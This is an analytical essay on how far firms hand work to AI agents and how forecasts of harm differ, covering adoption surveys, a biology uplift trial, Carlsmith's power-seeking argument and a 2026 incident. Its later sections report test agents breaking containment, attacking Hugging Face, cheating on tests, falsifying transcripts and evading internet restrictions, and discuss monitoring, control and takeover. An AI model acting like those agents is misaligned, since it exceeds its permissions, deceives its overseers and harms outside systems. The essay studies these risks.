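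Interviews help explain where the extra work is delayed. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the obstacles interviewees mentioned included the volume of AI output that people had to check (49 times), staff resistance (43), and the need for expert review and testing (42). In software, people still had to review changes, agree on new features and make management decisions.

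People have more control over the work at some of these steps than at others. Whoever chooses the feature decides what the firm will build, while a reviewer can reject the result but may have no say in what comes next. If a firm responds to the backlog by training more reviewers, people keep their control over the work, but if it stops reviewing most changes, the AI gains some of that control without being given a new job.

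One company in the interviews had hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. But employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking some applications when two would have been enough. Checking those applications therefore took more than five times as much staff time as necessary, and much of the expected saving depended on persuading employees to spend less time checking.

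Firms usually kept some of the benefit despite such bottlenecks. The economists examined roughly 300 uses of AI, and 55% of them increased the amount or quality of work. Other stages of the process limited the result in 6%, and checking used up the time saved in another 5%. Most of these firms could therefore gain from AI while people kept their place in the process, though the figures come from interviews, not company accounts.

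Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Waiting for human input caused 80% of session delays, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What adoption figures can show

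McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Use is lower across US firms as a whole. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August.

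Many agents still do only part of a process. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations surveyed used them for workflows with several stages, and 16% for processes that ran from end to end or across several teams. Anthropic sells agents, so the true shares may be lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite these figures as support for slow diffusion, especially since the use of agents rose while the share of firms reporting a profit effect did not. But the figures don't show that people will stay in charge, because a firm that adopts AI slowly may eventually hand over everything, and one that adopts it quickly may keep every decision about goals.

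People who expect AI to run the work can point out that the share of large companies scaling agents grew by almost half in a year. Profits may also follow once firms have reorganised. But none of these surveys measures who sets an agent's goals or how often people overrule it.

### Why firms might let go

Errors have been firms' strongest reason for keeping people involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude's success rate on API requests fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to 45% for those over five hours, reaching 50% at an estimated 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai conversations, where users could correct Claude, Anthropic estimated that success wouldn't fall to 50% until tasks took about 19 hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of human help, because people may bring different tasks to a chat. The data are also from November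 2025, and better models will have made errors a weaker reason for keeping people involved since then.

Liability is likely to last longer, but it is a weaker reason to keep people directing the work than it seems. If Claudius had signed the onion contract, a court would have held people or a company responsible. Yet an owner can be liable for decisions she didn't make, as employers already are. The person who must answer for the AI doesn't have to choose its next step, although a large enough risk would give her good reason to.

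Trust and regulation seem to matter less to the firms in Anthropic's interviews. They mentioned sceptical clients 13 times and limits set by regulators only four times. However, TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out that the sample contains only firms that kept using Claude. A hospital that gave up after talking to its lawyers wouldn't appear in it. Staff resistance was much more common and led one company to abandon an agent it had already introduced. But employees can resist effectively only while the firm needs their expertise to set up the system or check its work.

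Speed and cost, however, favour handing over the running of work, and increasingly so as AI improves. Branwen's argument that competition favours agents already fits the execution of software work, where tests catch many errors with little effort, but not yet the management of a shop. A rival has no reason to copy Luna while the shop is losing money, and in September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as still losing money fast.

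The case for delegating execution is currently much stronger than the case for delegating management. That could change quickly if errors are the main obstacle, because the change would require no new law or new attitude to liability.

The best indicator of such a change would be the share of planning decisions that people make, which was about 70% in Anthropic's coding sessions. A reliable measure would need to include agents that run unattended, follow the same firms over time, and give more weight to decisions with more money at stake. It would also need to count a plan as the AI's if people approved it without being able to judge it. A fall from 70% to 30% among expert users whose projects kept succeeding would be strong evidence that firms were handing over direction because it was profitable. If only the human share of execution decisions fell, for example from 20% to 5%, the AI would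 be doing more of the work while people still decided what work to do.

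## How the two views change forecasts of harm

People who expect AI to be used as a tool forecast different harms from those who expect it to act as an agent. People can misuse an AI that only gives analysis or advice, act on its mistakes or come to depend on it, and whoever owns the best one gains power over everyone else. Agents carry all these risks, as well as the risks of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct what it does.

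### Harms that don't require an agent

| Harm | When AI only gives answers | What changes when AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person gets dangerous advice but has to carry it out | The AI can carry out part of the plan |
| Error | Somebody has to act on the wrong answer | The mistake can take effect before anybody sees it |
| Over-reliance | Staff approve answers they can't judge | Staff lose track of what the AI has done |
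| Power for the owner | The owner plans better than rivals do | The owner also depends less on people who might refuse an order |
| Misalignment | Flattering or slanted answers can steer people | The system can pursue the unintended aim itself |
| Loss of control | Unlikely while people can ignore the advice | People may be unable to stop the system |

Epic's sepsis tool did not act on its own, but doctors who trusted it could have left patients untreated. Narayanan and Kapoor think such over-reliance is less common than surveys of AI use suggest. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that most US doctors reported using AI in 2024, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They expect liability and professional rules to keep doctors careful.

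Those rules don't protect somebody who talks to a chatbot alone at home. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when they wrote in September 2025. So even people who correctly predict what AI tools can do can misjudge which harms will matter.

Keeping AI obedient leaves the owner's power intact and may increase it. A dictator needs police and officials who will follow orders, and an AI that always obeyed could replace many of them. Amodei writes in "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk because they control the models and could use them to influence millions of customers.

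### Could a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

Amodei worries most about misuse in biology, where an attack could kill a great many people and is hard to defend against. He sees a serious risk that, over a few years and with millions of potential attackers, an attack will cause millions of casualties, though he doesn't expect one as soon as AI makes it widely possible.

The best public test of how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the models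 ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also more likely to reach nearly every intermediate step. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

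These results are evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but they do not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also inexperienced with AI. Two fifths of those with access to it never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

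Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but they might also have better models and more skill. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Even a modest effect could matter if the harm were large enough. Suppose that without AI, the chance of a catastrophic attack by an unskilled person were 1% over a decade. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the chance would rise to about 1.4%, or to about 2.6% at the top of the trial's range. It would rise further if AI encouraged more people to try.

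The trial also shows why biology's bottlenecks affect harm as well as benefit. The participants had to do the bench work themselves, just as human staff might do it for Amodei's virtual biologist. Robots that made this work easier for legitimate laboratories could also make it easier for an attacker who gained access to them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasts of loss of control rely more on argument than on experiment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument into six premises. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

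The AI systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability below assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
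| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

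Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. When he put low and high values into the same calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, so the structure of the argument is more useful than the final figure.

A forecaster who expects AI to remain a tool will mainly dispute the second premise. The probabilities of the other five multiply to 6.4%, so the total is 6.4% times the probability assigned to the second. If that probability is 40%, the total is 2.6%, and if it is 20%, the total is 1.3%.

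Carlsmith accepts that the tool view could be right, because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task by looking at how humans do it. Specialised systems might therefore do most of the work without planning as an agent does, either individually or as a group. But he thinks planning with a broad understanding of the world is so useful in business, politics and research that developers will probably want systems that can do it.

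The second premise concerns incentives, so it can be true even if developers hold back. Aguirre, for example, wants legal limits because he thinks companies would otherwise build such systems. If governments enforced his limits, the incentives might remain, but fewer dangerous systems would be deployed, making the fourth premise less likely. A forecaster can see the effect of developers not building or deploying agents at all by reading the second premise as a prediction about what developers will do and lowering its probability in the same way.

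That prediction has little bearing on how hard it would be to make an agent safe, or on whether humanity could recover if one sought power. In the simple calculation, the probabilities of the first, third, fifth and sixth premises don't change, and neither does the fourth's once somebody has deployed such systems. In practice, some of them might fall too. Carlsmith lowers the third from 40% to 35% in a shorter version of the argument that doesn't assume strong incentives, because systems that seek power would then look less attractive to deploy.

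AI companies now sell agents, and AI can out-persuade elite debaters, so someone might conclude that Carlsmith's first two premises have already come true. The probabilities of the remaining four multiply to 9.9%, which would nearly double his original total without any new evidence that alignment is hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use agents, but think controls can prevent serious damage and stop it from spreading, so their view would mostly lower the fourth and fifth premises. Halving both would reduce Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%, as would lowering the second premise to 20%. Neither change would account for misuse, which Carlsmith leaves out of his estimate. A forecaster who was certain that AI would remain a tool could put Carlsmith's figure at zero and still expect people to cause a catastrophe by misusing it.

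### Does control require alignment?

Amodei's warnings don't depend on Carlsmith's route to catastrophe. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks people have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for proof. He also rejects the opposite claim, that AI trained to follow instructions won't do anything dangerous unprompted. Developers have already seen models deceive people, attempt blackmail and cheat in tests.

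Amodei argues that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it may become persistent and destructive as models grow more capable. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, or take a moral principle to an extreme. He doesn't claim that any one of these is likely. This makes his argument harder to refute than a specific prediction of power-seeking, but it gives forecasters no obvious way to calculate the probability of harm.

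Narayanan and Kapoor would try to make the answer matter less by controlling AI without having to align it. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. If an AI can't reach a weapon, a bank account or the wider internet, people don't have to know everything about its goals. The two also hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

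This argument is strong when a system's owners really do limit its access. To do so, they have to find the gaps in their defences before the AI does, and keep the limits in place even when they slow down valuable work. The events of summer 2026 tested both conditions before the models were released to the public.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marked the tests) rather than by stealing the answers.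 Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which carried out the investigation with Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 other incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or invented results. Anthropic had also reported agents that left their test environments to cheat. These incidents show that the problem wasn't confined to one company, but they can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published how many times agents ran without trouble.

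OpenAI slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In August the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

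Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. The pauses show that a company can respond to such a warning even when doing so does it some harm, but the September case shows that the first response didn't stop every agent from reaching outside systems.

### A security failure or a misdirected goal?

Many security specialists see the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as an ordinary failure to contain software. The engineer Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* faults OpenAI for insufficient monitoring and preparation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that people chose the goal, the tools and the permissions. He adds that a network rule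 can enforce a boundary, but an instruction to the model cannot.

This explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they could pass only by cheating. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. An employee's theft would be comparable, but a bad presentation would not. By that definition the attack was misaligned, even if the agents were aiming only for a test score.

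METR's finding still makes the incident less alarming than a deliberate attempt to seize power. An agent that wants to pass a test may stop once it has passed, while one that wants lasting power has reason to continue. But the agents sought access to another company's systems as a means to an end, which is a much smaller version of the pattern Carlsmith worries about. An agent with a more ambitious goal could use the same means.

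Cotra draws a more pessimistic conclusion than the investigation. In a Planned Obsolescence post, she calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression that can't be checked against any scale, but it draws attention to how quickly the incidents had grown, which a forecast based only on the damage would miss.

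The two explanations can both be true. The company Luta Security blames misdirected optimisation and also says that a single vulnerable program separated the model from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes planned work on containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Better containment might have prevented the attack without changing what the agents tried to do. If later agents kept trying to leave well-secured tests, that would support the concern about goals even if they never succeeded.

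### An agent's benefits with a tool's risks

A forecaster seems inconsistent if they expect AI to run laboratories and companies but count only the dangers of an analysis tool. Carlsmith writes that leaving AI systems without broad planning ability would reduce the risk he describes, but would also "substantially curtail" what they can do. Amodei largely avoids the inconsistency by using the same definition of powerful AI in his essay on benefits and his essay on risks.

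However, the rule that nobody may combine an agent's benefits with a tool's risks is too strict, because it treats scope and direction as one thing. When AI did all the thinking in the drug laboratory, waiting for scientists' approval removed only a small part of a 2.3-fold speedup, but half of a tenfold one. A forecaster could reasonably claim most of the smaller gain and a lower risk of loss of control, provided the scientists could recognise a bad proposal. Forecasting the full tenfold gain while counting on the safety of those approvals would be inconsistent.

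The link can also be weaker because unreliable AI is less useful. A drug company wouldn't want an agent that falsified its results, so developers may have to solve part of the alignment problem to get large benefits. That incentive helps only with faults that show up in ordinary use. Carlsmith's third premise covers systems that look attractive to deploy despite a hidden tendency to seek power, and a company might profit from such a system for years before discovering the tendency.

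Harm from AI can come before the benefits. A new drug must pass trials before it reaches patients, while the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A person can therefore expect slow economic growth but serious danger soon. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader could accept only one. But the attack counts against their view that risks arise at deployment, unless deployment includes any test in which an agent might reach an outside system.

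### What defenders of each approach can say

Those who want AI without agency can treat the incidents as evidence for their proposal. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that today's training rewards models for cheating when they can get away with it. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the evidence. Bengio's Scientist AI would not be trained to succeed at tasks in the world, so such failures are a reason to test his method and don't show that it can't work.

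His approach would still have to compete with agents. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some dangerous systems are deployed, so one company could cause the damage even if nine others had switched to a safer design. To prevent that, the safer design must be good enough that companies prefer it, or governments must be willing to restrict the alternative. The approach also needs separate protection against misuse, since a system without goals of its own could still answer a terrorist's question.

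Defenders of human control can reply that the attack exposed mistakes that can be fixed. OpenAI could restrict its agents' access more tightly, keep their records where the agents couldn't alter them, and stop a test at the first sign of unauthorised communication. These measures don't require understanding an agent's goals. People also detected the attack, investigated it and paused later work, which is how they have made other technologies safer.

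Control becomes harder, though, when there is too much activity for people to inspect. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Simple barriers that don't depend on an AI's honesty would help, but when one failed, people would still need a reliable way to find out what had happened.

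The number of agents matters too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in a test's defences. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and that agent might tell the others. If better security reduced each agent's chance tenfold, the overall chance would fall to about 11%. But over ten such tests, the chance that at least one agent finds a gap would again be about 70%, so a company that runs more agents every month has to keep improving its safeguards to keep the risk from rising.
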